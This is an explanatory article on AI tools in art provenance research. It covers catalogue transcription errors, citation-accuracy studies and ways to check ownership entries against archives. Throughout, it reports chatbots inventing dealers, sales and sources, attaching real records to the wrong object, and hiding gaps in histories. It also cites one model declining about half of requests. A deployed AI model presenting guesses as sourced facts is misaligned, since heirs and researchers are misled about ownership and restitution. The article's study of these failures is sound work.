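Some lots never reach the index. In *Tracing the art market*, Daquino, Mambelli and colleagues tested a system for the Federico Zeri Foundation in Bologna, which is digitising 1,900 auction catalogues from 1869 to 1929. In a sample of 20 catalogues with 13,350 lots, the system omitted 449 lots, or 3.4%. Another 520 records, equivalent to 3.9% of the lots, were wrongly split, duplicated or misnumbered. These errors occurred partly because the model reading the pages sometimes hallucinated, repeating some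 lots and leaving out others. The figures come from a version that excluded pages with illustrations, because an earlier version had mistaken many picture captions for lots.

Handwritten notes are harder to read than print, but they often contain information that the printed entry lacks. The Dix record gives no buyer or price, for example, but someone at an auction may have written both in the margin of a catalogue. In *Machine Learning Meets Provenance Research*, Lang (2025) tested ChatGPT and two transcription programs, Transkribus and eScriptorium, on such notes in German Sales catalogues. Lang found great potential but concluded that the work needs new models trained on these catalogues.

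In a pilot project described in its *Digitisation and automated transcription of historical auction catalogues* (2025), the Royal Museum of Fine Arts in Antwerp (KMSKA) tried transcribing 65 catalogues with eScriptorium. A model trained on 19th-century French read the print reasonably well but failed on the handwriting. The museum got better results from a model that extracted only the lot number, artist, title, buyer and price.

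A perfect transcription can still name the wrong buyer, because the original note may be wrong. According to Heidelberg University Library's *Hand copies and protocol catalogues*, people who attended auctions usually noted only the lots that interested them, and their notes are not always reliable. The library distinguishes these from the copies that auction house employees annotated for internal use. An index should record who wrote each note, if known, because an unknown annotator's note is weaker evidence than the auction house's own record.

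### When the search finds the wrong lot, or none

Suppose an heir owns a Dix watercolour of a woman, and the picture was never auctioned before the war. The search finds a different Dix watercolour of a woman in a 1931 auction catalogue, and the model includes that sale in the history of the heir's picture. The auction house, the date and the link to the catalogue are all real, and a short catalogue entry may not give the heir enough detail to spot the mistake.

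Catalogue shorthand makes this worse. Henrickson and colleagues cite "Gegenstück z. Vor.", which means that a lot is the companion piece to the previous one. Once software indexes each lot separately, that phrase no longer shows what the object looks like. The researchers compare a provenance search to "assembling a reviewable shortlist of plausible candidates". A tool that lists five possible lots, with each one's differences from the heir's watercolour, is therefore safer than one that returns a single match.

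A model can also fall back on memory when a search finds nothing useful. An assistant might search the web for a drawing's pre-war owner, find only a biography of the artist, and then add a dealer that it guessed. The link to the biography works, so the user may assume that the dealer's name came from there too. (Whether a cited page supports the statement next to it is a separate problem.)

Developers can prevent some inventions by programming the tool to print "no record found", with the databases and spellings it searched, instead of asking the model for an answer. This is simple when a database query returns nothing. A similarity search always returns something, so the developer has to set a minimum score for a match. A high minimum will reject some genuine matches, especially terse entries, while a low one will accept the sale of a different drawing.

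"No record found" does not mean that no sale took place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tool had both the omission rate from Bologna and the first-stage recall for specific questions from the German Sales test. It would then find

0.966 × 0.852 ≈ 0.82

or about 82% of the relevant lots in the catalogues it covered. An heir could get an empty result for nearly one lot in five that a catalogue does list. Sales outside those catalogues, including most private sales, would not appear at all.

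Searching the open web turns up more material, but that includes sale listings whose histories nobody has checked, some of which repeat a chatbot's earlier invention. A tool limited to archives and scanned catalogues avoids most of those listings but misses useful material elsewhere.

### The builders' case and the doubts

The main arguments for these tools are that they save time and improve access. Shir Kochavi, a provenance researcher who gave feedback on the German Sales tool, told Henrickson and colleagues that it helps with scanning long lists, and that slow research can delay restitution to Holocaust survivors and their families. Sandra van Ginhoven, who heads the Getty Provenance Index, praised it for letting people ask questions in ordinary language and for retrieving accurate results that complement the existing search. These informed opinions followed demonstrations and consultations,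 not a trial that timed researchers with and without the tool.

Joel Greenberg, whose nonprofit Art Ashes helps families recover looted art, told NHPR that the relevant records are scattered around the world and that a system that could search all the databases would be very useful. The Santa Clara team's assistant currently searches only one database, which covers works that passed through a single museum in Paris. The Nazis stole more than 600,000 artworks and other cultural objects across Europe, and the team hopes to add more databases.

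Carla Shapreau, who teaches cultural property law at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the assistant shows promise but wants it to link to scans of the original confiscation and claim files. She told NHPR that online summaries like those in the Jeu de Paume database can contain errors, and said, "It's all speculative if you can't look at the evidence." The builders largely agree that the summaries can contain errors. Santa Clara University calls the database messy and "error-filled". Michael Santoro, one of the three professors, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *To recover artworks looted by the Nazis researchers are getting creative* that information in such databases may be incomplete or flawed, "sometimes on purpose".

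Shapreau's demand matters more for preventing false entries. If a summary names the wrong owner, a language model that reads only the summary cannot correct the mistake, and better retrieval will only return it faster. A researcher with a scan of the confiscation file could catch it. The German Sales tool already links to scanned catalogues, though a catalogue is a seller's description and can be wrong about the object.

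Marc Masurovsky, co-founder of the Holocaust Art Restitution Project, is more sceptical. "People find looted art without resorting to AI," Masurovsky told NHPR, adding that many archives remain undigitised and subject to privacy laws. Even published records can be hard to interpret because the cases are complex. Coverage may also be slow to improve. JDCRP's *Populating Legacy Explorer* says the foundation is still choosing which archives to add next and will ask each one how much of its material is digital. If it starts with the easiest ones, the paper-only archives will be the last to become searchable.

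Masurovsky's objection is strong against anyone who treats an empty search as proof or expects a chatbot to reconstruct a whole object history, but weaker against using the tools to find leads in records that are already online. A researcher who gets 20 possible lots in a minute may save days even if 19 are wrong, as long as they check the catalogues before recording any of them.

The Santa Clara team also plans to look for patterns among known looted works, then search for the same patterns in databases where nobody has yet identified looted art. Many works that were never looted would presumably share some of those patterns, such as a sale in Paris in 1941. Lu says the aim is to give researchers high-risk works to investigate, which is a sensible use of a match. If someone recorded the match as a confiscation in an object history, the entry would be invented, even though every record behind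 it was real.

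## What should a citation show?

A link to a genuine record does not make the entry beside it true. A citation in an object history can answer four separate questions, and a working link settles only the first:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the passage that the citation refers to?
3. Does the passage support what the entry states about the sale, owner or mark?
4. Does the passage concern this object?

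Suppose the heir's Dix watercolour of a woman, from the earlier made-up example, measures 48 × 36 cm. A chatbot supplies the entry "auction, Berlin, 12 May 1931, lot 88" and quotes the catalogue: "Otto Dix, female portrait, watercolour, 1922". A library has the catalogue, and the quotation, house, date and lot number are all correct, but the catalogue gives the size as 39 × 30 cm. A sheet of paper can't be enlarged, so unless the cataloguer measured only the part visible inside the mount, lot 88 was a different watercolour and the entry is a misattached record.

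General tests of citations seldom ask the fourth question, because few claims in medicine or law depend on the identity of one physical thing.

### Invented sources

Nobody seems to have measured citation accuracy for ownership histories, so the figures below come from other fields, mainly medicine, law and general web research.

Models are especially prone to inventing sources when they answer from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked models to supply it without web search. About 55% of the answers named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. The test was harsh because the missing reference in 50 of the passages was itself invented,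 so there may have been no real paper to name. A model is in a similar position when an heir asks it about a sale that never took place.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10%, but it declined 52% of the requests. Of the answers it gave, 21% were inventions.

Even when the models named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they often got the authors wrong. The journal was right in 97% of these references and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Typically, the models gave the correct first author and made up the others. A citation to a sale could be wrong in the same way, with the right auction house and year but the wrong lot.

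Some newer models do far better when citing Thai law. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none, while Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Across all 33 models tested, about four-fifths of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest gave a nonexistent section of a real law. But a country's statutes are a finite set of published texts, and a model has probably seen them more often than a minor auction catalogue from 1931.

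Web search brings a different problem, because a link may fail even if the page was once real. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems, all now old. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of all links were invented, although some may have been real pages that nobody archived.

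None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy. But about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, a program that searches in many steps and writes a long report, had once worked. A researcher who finds a dead link to a dealer's website should therefore look for an archived copy before calling the source invented.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

*ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes invented references from statements that depart from a real source, and gives an example of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro linked to a page that did not exist. OpenAI's research agent made a claim about a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published a paper on the subject, but the agent's report did not cite that paper.

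Citing a real source that does not support the claim can be much more common than inventing one. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models access to medical databases and checked 4,863 of their citations. The models had invented 0.7% of the identifiers. A language model given each paper's title and abstract judged that 15.9% of the real identifiers led to a paper that did not support the claim, and a second model judged that 10.6% did. Non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer, so both figures are rough.

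In one case, a model's answer put a Covid vaccine's effectiveness at about 91%. The percentage was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the identifier it cited belonged to a study of eye disease. Similarly, a link to the wrong catalogue doesn't prove that a sale never happened.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

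More searching made the citations worse. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its claims, but with a limit of 150 they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

These scores may be somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the test software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the model may have cited the source for only some of them. But someone reading an ownership history with one link at the end also has to guess which sentences the link supports.

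*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) is the nearest parallel to the fourth question. Zyskind gave six current OpenAI and Anthropic models 40 research questions that new papers had just answered, but not the papers themselves. In 43 cases, a model described an older paper as answering the question completely or in all but one respect. Of these claims, 34 were wrong because the older paper differed in several important ways. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

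In a related test with altered questions, models overstated how well a paper matched the question 48% of the time when Zyskind had based the question on that paper, and 6% of the time for other papers that differed from the question as much. If object histories work similarly, a model is most likely to overstate the match between the heir's watercolour and the record of another Dix of the same subject and year. It may help to open a new conversation, paste in the catalogue entry and the object's description, and ask for every difference between them.

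### Minimum citations

A good citation lets a reader find the same line in the source without asking the person who wrote the entry. Object histories have not usually allowed this. Rother, Koss and Mariani explain in *Taking Care of History* (2022) that researchers draw on catalogues, contracts, wills, photographs and labels, but by convention reduce what they find to a list of names.

The table lists the minimum a citation should show for four kinds of entry. A shelfmark is the code that an archive or library uses to locate an item.

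| Kind of entry | Minimum citation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auction sale | Catalogue, sale date, lot number and an image of the page | Galerie Fischer, Lucerne, *Gemälde und Plastiken moderner Meister aus deutschen Museen*, 30 June 1939, lot 37, with page image |
| Dealer's purchase or sale | Ledger, page and stock number | Made up: Galerie Anton Reuss, Munich, stock book 3, p. 41, no. 2206 |
| Archive document | Repository and shelfmark, plus the date or number of the sheet | Bundesarchiv, B323/652, property card, Linz no. 3877 |
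| Collector's mark | Photograph of the mark on the object, plus its number in a reference work | Made up: blue stamp, lower left of the back, photograph 4; no. 1187 in a named dictionary of marks |

The citation should include an image of the page, because a lot number alone doesn't show what the lot was. The image should include the headings above the lot, since the artist's name may appear only there. An entry that names the buyer also needs a second source, such as a marked-up copy of the catalogue or the auction house's own records.

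When a citation names a dealer, the stock number does much to identify the object. Mariani, Rother and Koss note in *Teaching Provenance to AI* that an inventory number, together with archival records, can distinguish two untitled paintings by the same artist in one auction. The number may also survive on a label on the back of the object, which would link the object directly to the dealer's ledger.

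An archive's shelfmark may lead to a box of hundreds of sheets, so the citation should also identify the sheet. For a mark, a photograph is more important than the reference number. The number records someone's opinion that the stamp matches a published one, and a later reader can't check that opinion without seeing the stamp.

These details don't fully answer the fourth question, so whoever writes the entry should add a sentence explaining why the record concerns this object and noting anything that doesn't fit: "Size, date and signature match; the catalogue does not mention the tear at upper right."

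A short note in an object history can be very useful. Mariani (2026), in *Vague, Incomplete, Subjective, and Uncertain Information in Digital History*, discusses the Art Institute of Chicago's history of *Cagnes*, a 1910 painting by André Derain. According to the history, Galerie Kahnweiler in Paris "probably acquired" it from the artist. After a gap, Louis Lion & Co. of New York had it by February 1957 and sold it that month to another dealer, Knoedler, which sold it to the museum in 1960.

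The note for Lion cites an inscription on the back of the painting. It also cites a letter from Knoedler dated 8 April 1975, with a copy in the museum's file, as a source for this entry and what follows. The inscription is good evidence on the fourth question because it is on the object. Knoedler's letter is valuable because the firm took part in the 1957 sale, but the firm wrote it 18 years later. The Kahnweiler entry cites nothing, though the word "probably" at least shows that it is uncertain.

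### What software can check

Software can test whether a link opens, whether an identifier belongs to the title beside it, whether a quotation appears on the page, and whether a date and lot number fall within the sale. These checks are quick and worth running on every entry. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 6.1% to 0.1%.

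The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or asked for payment. In a sample of 600 such links, 89% led to pages that were live or merely blocked. Similarly, Jeong's first count treated busy servers as missing records and overstated invention more than tenfold. A checker should therefore report "could not check" separately from "not found".

Checking quotations from scanned catalogues requires allowing for some transcription errors, but allowing even one wrong character would accept "lot 31" as a match for "lot 37". A sensible rule is to match words loosely and numbers exactly, and to show the user the scanned page whenever a number doesn't match.

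Checkers also raise false alarms. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for false or inaccurate academic references. The share of good references that a tool wrongly flagged ranged from 4% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. If 50 references in 1,000 were bad, it would flag

0.906 × 50 ≈ 45 bad references and 0.154 × 950 ≈ 146 good ones

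so only about 24% of its warnings would be right.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of good references it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. A tool that treated auction catalogues the same way would reject many real but obscure ones. The test also covered only bibliographic details, so even a perfect score would not answer the third and fourth questions.

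A person usually has to confirm that two records describe the same object. Software can detect that 39 × 30 cm differs from 48 × 36 cm, but someone has to find out whether the cataloguer measured the sheet, the image or the frame. Titles change, restorers remove labels, and many old catalogue entries have no photograph. The deciding evidence is often on the back of the picture, so somebody has to take it off the wall. If the identification is still uncertain, the entry in the object history should read "possibly lot 88" and include the reasons.

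### Recording doubt

Mariani separates four things that people often lump together as uncertainty. The Derain history contains all of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the history of *Cagnes* |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The event is certain, but its date or place is approximate | Lion had it "by Feb. 1957" |
| Incompleteness | Information is missing | Nobody knows how the painting got from Kahnweiler to Lion |
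| Subjectivity | Somebody reached a conclusion from particular sources | The museum relied on Knoedler's letter |
| Uncertainty | The event itself may not have happened | Kahnweiler "probably" bought it from Derain |

A chatbot can easily lose the difference between vagueness and uncertainty when it rewrites an entry. "Possibly sold in Berlin in 1931" leaves open whether there was a sale, while "Sold in Berlin about 1931" states the sale as fact and gives only the year as approximate.

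A vague date can still be useful if the record gives its limits. Lion must have acquired *Cagnes* between 1910, when Derain painted it, and 28 February 1957. Mariani narrows this to 1949 or later, because a Getty database of names lists the firm as in business from that year. The 1949 limit depends on another source, so it needs its own citation.

Museums can make their object histories readable by software with Linked Art, a data model from a community of cultural institutions. It simplifies CIDOC CRM, an international standard for museum information, and stores each event with its parties, place and time. The museum's purchase of *Cagnes* "in 1960" gets an earliest date of 1 January and a latest date of 31 December, so the record is no more exact than the original wording. But Linked Art deliberately leaves out uncertainty and who made each claim, because including them would make the model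 harder to use. On its own, it has no standard way to record the "probably" in front of Kahnweiler's purchase.

Mariani proposes publishing each event as a separate unit that others can cite. One part describes the event, another records who concluded that it happened, when they concluded it and from which sources, and a third gives the unit's own author, date and licence. The second part also labels the conclusion "true", "probably", "possibly" or "obsolete". Two researchers can then publish conflicting accounts of the same sale, and a museum can mark a discredited claim of ownership as obsolete instead of deleting it. Mariani concedes that this may be too demanding for many museum staff, and the number of existing histories makes it harder still.

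No data model can store an unknown owner, but software can detect a gap when the person who received an object in one event is not the person who parted with it in the next. An invented "private collection, Paris" that bought *Cagnes* from Kahnweiler and sold it to Lion would make the parties match, so the software would no longer report a gap.

### Recording what the AI did

Each claim should have its own source. An entry such as "Fischer, Lucerne, 30 June 1939, lot 37, to the Kunstmuseum Basel for 2,100 francs" makes at least three claims: that the lot was in the sale, that Basel bought it, and that Basel paid 2,100 francs. A single link at the end doesn't show which of these it supports.

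Evidence from research agents suggests that mixing sources also causes errors. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied systems in which one model searches, another writes notes and a third assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the search stage made mistakes in 62% of sentences that summarised several documents, but in only 4% of extracts copied from a single one. The researchers checked the extracts only for missing context, which is an easier test. The model that assembled AI-Q's reports introduced about 85% of the errors in those reports. Telling that model to avoid uncited information, and giving it the sources' own words instead of notes, raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

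A model's unsupported suggestion should stay out of the object history altogether, even with "possibly" in front of it. In a published history, "possibly" tells readers that a researcher weighed some evidence, and a chatbot's guess may have none behind it. Such suggestions belong in a separate list of leads. Anna, who asked a chatbot about her inherited drawing, could have recorded its answer like this:

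| Field | Anna's record |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | With Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, by 1931 |
| Status | Lead, not part of the object history |
| Origin | Chatbot's name and version, date, file name of the saved conversation |
| Supporting record | None found |
| Searches | Catalogues and databases consulted, with spellings and dates |
| Checked by | Anna, with the date |

Her object history would then read: "Owners before 1968 unknown. Bought in Munich by the owner's grandfather, 1968 [receipt]; by descent to the present owner." A valuer who copied it would not repeat the name Lenz.

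If a model helped with an entry that has a source, the note should specify how. From a note like "Handwriting transcribed by a language model, buyer's name checked against the page image by A. Weber", a later reader can see where a mistake could have entered. "Prepared with AI assistance" is too vague, because the model might have translated one word or chosen the auction lot.

Anna should save the whole conversation as a file, including her own questions, since a leading question may have produced the name. She can't rely on asking again later, because the model may give a different answer or the company may have withdrawn it. She should also keep copies of any pages the chatbot cited. If she finds Lenz in a 1931 exhibition catalogue with a matching description of the drawing, the entry should cite the catalogue, and she should keep the chat in her file to record why she looked there.

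## How can an entry be checked?

A chatbot's entry usually comes without a page image or a stock number, so whoever checks it has to find the record first and then compare it with the object. Before searching, it helps to write down the object's artist, subject, material, size and signature, along with every label, stamp and number on the back, and to take photographs. This is best done first because people who have already found a promising record tend to notice only the details that match it.

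### Sales

The first step is to check that the auction took place. For German, Austrian and Swiss sales, the place to start is Heidelberg University Library's *Bibliography of Auction Catalogues 1901-1945*. It lists auction houses by country and city, with each firm's street address, main owner and years in business, and gives the number of lots and the type of objects in individual sales. An entry can fail this check before anyone opens a catalogue, for example if the house had closed before the date given for the sale, or if the sale had 400 lots and the entry names lot 612.

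A catalogue shows only that an auction house planned a sale. The bibliography also gives the locations of about 2,000 copies annotated with prices and the names of buyers and sellers. An annotated copy may show that the auction took place and that the lot sold.

For older sales, the standard list of auction catalogues is by Frits Lugt, a Dutch art historian and collector. Its first volume, from 1938, covers catalogues from 1600 to 1825, according to *Frits Lugt*, a page by Fondation Custodia, the Paris foundation that holds his collection. The list is incomplete. *The Getty Provenance Index steams ahead* (2016) reports that Getty's indexing projects found many catalogues that nobody had recorded, especially German and Belgian ones.

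The next step is to find the lot in a scan of the catalogue and compare its description with the object's artist, subject, material, size, signature and inscriptions. A different title means little, because owners and dealers rename pictures. A different year beside the signature normally rules the lot out, as does a seated figure where the object shows a standing one.

### Dealers

Checking that a dealer existed is much easier than checking that the dealer handled a particular object. Heidelberg University Library's *German Sales* page describes a directory of art dealers that accompanies the digitised catalogues. Getty's *What's Covered* describes an index to about 20,000 folders on collectors, dealers and auctioneers. Anyone can search the index for a name, but the folders are in the Getty library in Los Angeles. A name authority, a reference list that groups the variant forms of a name,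 shows which other spellings to try.

A checker needs the firm's stock book to connect the dealer with the object, but that book often no longer exists. Huemer (2014) writes in *Database of Knoedler Gallery Stock Books Now Online* that the business archives of several 19th-century Paris dealers, including Georges Petit, seem to be lost.

If two firms' books survive, a researcher can compare them. Jean-Léon Gérôme's *Prayer in the Mosque* appears in the books of both Goupil in Paris and Knoedler in New York. Goupil bought it from the artist on 23 September 1874 for 20,000 francs and sent it to Knoedler on commission. Two months later Knoedler sold it for $10,670 to Catharine Lorillard Wolfe, who left it to the Metropolitan Museum in 1887. Knoedler's early books include Goupil's stock numbers for pictures on consignment, so a researcher can match the two records by number.

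It is safer to search Knoedler's records by number than by title, because the firm's staff made up many of the titles. Getty notes that different ledgers can give considerably different titles for the same work.

### Marks

Lugt also compiled the standard dictionary of collectors' marks, published in 1921 with a supplement in 1956. An enlarged version has been free online since 2010. Rhea Sylvia Blok, a curator at the Fondation Custodia, explained how to search it in Trois Crayons' *Demystifying Drawings #7* (2024), a newsletter for drawings enthusiasts. Users enter the mark's text, image, technique and colour. Three legible letters are enough for a text search. If nothing matches, Blok advises removing a criterion and trying again, starting with colour, because the database may not include every ink colour a collector used.

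The user then has to compare the published image with a photograph of the mark on the object, because two collectors can share initials. Even a perfect match may not identify a collector. According to Fondation Custodia's *Collectors' Marks*, the database also includes marks of print publishers, dealers and mounters, and stamps from artists' estates.

A mark can also be less specific than the entry that cites it. In Trois Crayons' *Demystifying Drawings #8* (2024), Blok describes a stamp of the Earl of Dalhousie on drawings from two albums that the London dealers Colnaghi bought in 1922. The foundation doesn't know which member of the family compiled the album of Italian drawings that Lugt acquired. An entry based on that stamp can name the family, but if a model named a particular earl, the name would be a guess.

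### Archive references

A checker should look up an archive reference in the repository's own catalogue and then ask the staff. McQuirter (2026), the reference archivist at the Hagley Library in Delaware, gives this advice to the library's users in *AI for Archival Research?* Chatbots list items that do not exist, but they also list new acquisitions that staff have not yet processed, which a catalogue search may not find.

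Staff may also have better tools than the public. When the ICRC introduced its online catalogue, it mentioned that only its archivists could use a research tool for records of the 1940s and 1950s.

Anyone who asks an archive about a reference from a chatbot should say where it came from and list the searches already made. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the library will probably also tell users that it must limit the time it spends verifying information.

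### What the databases leave out

A failed search means little if the database doesn't cover the sale, dealer or mark in question. Getty gives 1650 to 1945 as the span of its sale catalogues, but the years covered vary a great deal by country. Getty's *Sales Catalog Files* has the clearest breakdown, though it describes photocopies whose coverage follows that of the index. Heidelberg University Library's *Project description* gives the limits of German Sales, and Getty's *M. Knoedler & Co. records, approximately 1848-1971* gives those of Knoedler's books.

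| Resource | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Getty Provenance Index, sale catalogues | More than 22,000 catalogues, including over 8,700 German sales from 1900 to 1945 | Apparently German sales from 1801 to 1899, French and Dutch sales after 1820, Belgian sales after 1840 and British sales after 1850 |
| German Sales, Heidelberg | Catalogues published in Germany, Austria and Switzerland up to 1949, some German-language ones from elsewhere, and some from occupied France and the Netherlands | Most other foreign catalogues, most catalogues after 1949, and any that nobody has found |
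| Knoedler stock books in the Getty index | 11 books of paintings, 1872–1970, with added details from 21 sales books | Most of the 60 surviving stock books, including those for watercolours and the London office |
| Lugt's database of marks | Marks on drawings and prints | Marks on paintings, sculpture and other objects, and marks not yet published |

The type of object also affects whether an index lists it. Garrison (2019), in *Getty Provenance Index*, announced more than 568,500 German auction records from 1900 to 1929, covering paintings, sculptures, drawings and miniatures. A print from one of the same sales would probably be missing from the index, though the scanned catalogue would still list it. A search of the scans can also miss a listed lot, because software transcribed the pages (*Digitized auction catalogs*). If the entry gives a date and a lot number, it is safer to open the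 catalogue and turn to the page.

Knoedler's archive is much larger than the part in the Getty index. The firm's founder was selling paintings by the late 1850s, but its stock books begin in 1872. Getty's *Finding aid for the M. Knoedler & Co. records, approximately 1848-1971* (2026) lists sales books from 1863, and separate commission books, inventory cards and print department records. Getty has digitised only selected portions of the archive. Knoedler rarely dealt in sculpture, tapestries or medals, and recorded those transactions among the paintings instead of in separate stock books. A missing index entry is therefore weaker evidence against a claimed Knoedler sale of a bronze than against a claimed sale of a Rembrandt.

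Lugt's database is still growing. The foundation started numbering new marks at L.3030, and in June 2026 the Daumier Register (2026), a catalogue of work by the French caricaturist Honoré Daumier, announced that its mark had become L.6381. If the foundation skipped no numbers, it has added about 3,350 marks. It publishes updates every month, and Blok says her team often has files on marks it has not yet published.

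### A worked example

Everything in this example is made up. Martin owns a watercolour of a harbour, 31 × 44 cm, signed "E. Brandt 1908". The back has a label that reads "Reuss 2206" and a blue oval stamp with the letters "HVK". He shows photographs to a chatbot, which gives him three entries: "Galerie Anton Reuss, Munich, 1912; Auktionshaus Merz, Berlin, 14 March 1929, lot 112; Heinrich von Kolbe, Dresden (collector's mark)."

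Martin starts with Reuss, because the label gives him a stock number. A Munich archive has the firm's ledger, which lists number 2206 as a harbour watercolour by Brandt, 31 × 44 cm. Reuss bought it from the artist in April 1912 and sold it in June to a Frau Stein of Augsburg. The number, artist, subject and size all match, so Martin can confirm the entry. He has also found an owner the chatbot left out.

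To check the auction, he looks up Merz in the bibliography. The firm was in business in Berlin from 1919 to 1933, but the bibliography lists no sale on 14 March 1929. In case the date is wrong, he opens the firm's two catalogues from that spring. One sale was of furniture, and lot 112 in the other was a clock. He then searches German Sales and the Getty index for "Brandt", "Brand" and "Hafen" (harbour) between 1925 and 1935, and finds nothing that fits.

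Martin searches for the stamp using "HVK", "oval" and "blue" and finds nothing. He drops "blue" and still finds nothing. Searching for "HVK" alone brings up Heinrich von Kolbe, a real Dresden collector. But Kolbe's stamp has the letters in a circle, and he died in 1905, three years before Brandt painted the harbour. The chatbot had linked a real collector to the wrong object. Martin sends a photograph of the stamp to the Fondation Custodia.

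| Entry | Result | What Martin records |
|---|---|---|
| Reuss, 1912 | Confirmed | In the object history: "Galerie Anton Reuss, Munich, bought from the artist, April 1912; Frau Stein, Augsburg, June 1912 [stock book 3, p. 41, no. 2206; label on the back]." |
| Merz, 1929 | Not found | In his list of leads: "No Merz sale on 14 March 1929 in the Heidelberg bibliography; no matching Brandt in German Sales or the Getty index, 1925–35", with the spellings he tried and the date |
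| Kolbe | Misattached | In the object history: "Blue oval stamp 'HVK' on the back, unidentified." In his file: "Not Kolbe's mark." |

The history now has a gap that begins with Frau Stein and covers the whole Nazi period. The chatbot's version had hidden it.

### Why "not found" is not "false"

Martin has good evidence that Kolbe never owned the watercolour, but his only evidence against the Merz sale is a search that found no record of it. How much that should count depends on how likely the sale was before the search, and on how often the search would have found a real sale.

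Suppose that 30 of every 100 sales that chatbots name without a source are real, and that Martin's search would find 80% of the real ones. (Nobody has measured the first figure.) The search then finds 24 of the 30 real sales and misses six. It also finds nothing for the 70 sales that never took place. That makes 76 failed searches, six of which concern real sales:

0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06/0.76 ≈ 0.08

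The Merz sale therefore still has about an 8% chance of being real. That is low enough to leave it out of a sale listing, but a family trying to find out whether a relative lost the picture in a forced sale may still have reason to write to an archive in Berlin.

The chance that a sale is real after a failed search depends heavily on how good the search is. If the search would find only 40% of real sales, a failure leaves a chance of about 20%. If the entry had named a London auction of 1890, which seems to fall outside the Getty index, searching the index would have left the chance unchanged at 30%. A researcher can roughly estimate a search's quality by trying it on 20 similar sales already known from museum histories. The estimate will probably be too high, because well-known sales are easier to find.

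A second, independent search that also finds 80% of real sales would reduce the 8% to less than 2%. The Getty index and German Sales are not independent, though. Getty's German records link to the German Sales scans in Heidelberg, so a catalogue missing from one is quite likely to be missing from the other. Searching both helps mainly when one of them has a name wrong.

A search for a buyer's name can miss a real purchase. *Auktionshausarchive sammeln* (Junglas and Seiß, 2025) describes the records of Hauswedell & Nolte, a Hamburg auction house. A client card shows that the Schiller National Museum in Marbach bought something at the firm's auction 133, but the record of that auction doesn't include the museum's name, so a search for it there would find nothing. The record does list "Zeller, Marbach", and Bernhard Zeller was the museum's director. He probably bought the work for the museum,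 although the prices on the two documents differ.

A search can also find a record that is wrong. In 1995 the psychiatrist Hans Joachim Kleinschmidt consigned a Max Pechstein watercolour to the same firm. His name is on the paper contract, but the firm's computer records list one of his relatives as the seller.

Librarians have found it difficult to prove that something does not exist. In *The Case of the Phantom Article* (Library of Virginia, 2023), librarian Rebecca Schneider describes helping a colleague look for a journal article from the 1970s. They did not find it in the print or digital versions of the journal, online indexes, the database JSTOR, the library catalogue WorldCat, old printed bibliographies or the endnotes of the author's other books. Schneider recognised ChatGPT's style in the short online post that had cited the article, and concluded that the software had made up the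 reference.

A published article should appear in an index, but an archive document may exist in only one copy. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Most auction lots and entries in dealers' stock books are probably more like archive documents in this respect.

Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can't prove an article is fictional, but she can tell the reader "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it". An object history can report a failed search in the same way, by naming the sources, spellings and years that were checked and the date of the search. "This sale never took place" claims too much, while "unverified" doesn't show whether anybody looked. A failed search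 isn't evidence of secrecy either. According to heise, the ICRC has had to point out that it isn't withholding the documents that nobody can find.

### Warning signs

Some features of an entry or an object history are reasons to check it sooner, though each can also appear in a true one. No one seems to have tested how well these features separate true entries from invented ones.

- **No gaps.** A complete chain from the artist to the present is rare enough to be suspicious. But some complete chains are true, such as the one that takes Gérôme's *Prayer in the Mosque* from the artist to the Metropolitan Museum in 13 years.
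- **Repeated wording.** Repetitive language was one of the details that made Schneider suspect ChatGPT, and identical descriptions gave away the insurance claimant's certificates. But honest cataloguers also repeat stock phrases.
- **A single source online.** Schneider and her colleague found the phantom article cited in only one place. The same is true of many real lots.
- **Misspelled names.** A firm is unlikely to misspell its own name on its invoices. It may well misspell other people's, though, and Hauswedell & Nolte's staff wrote the name of one regular buyer, the dealer C. G. Boerner, in many different ways in the record of a single auction.
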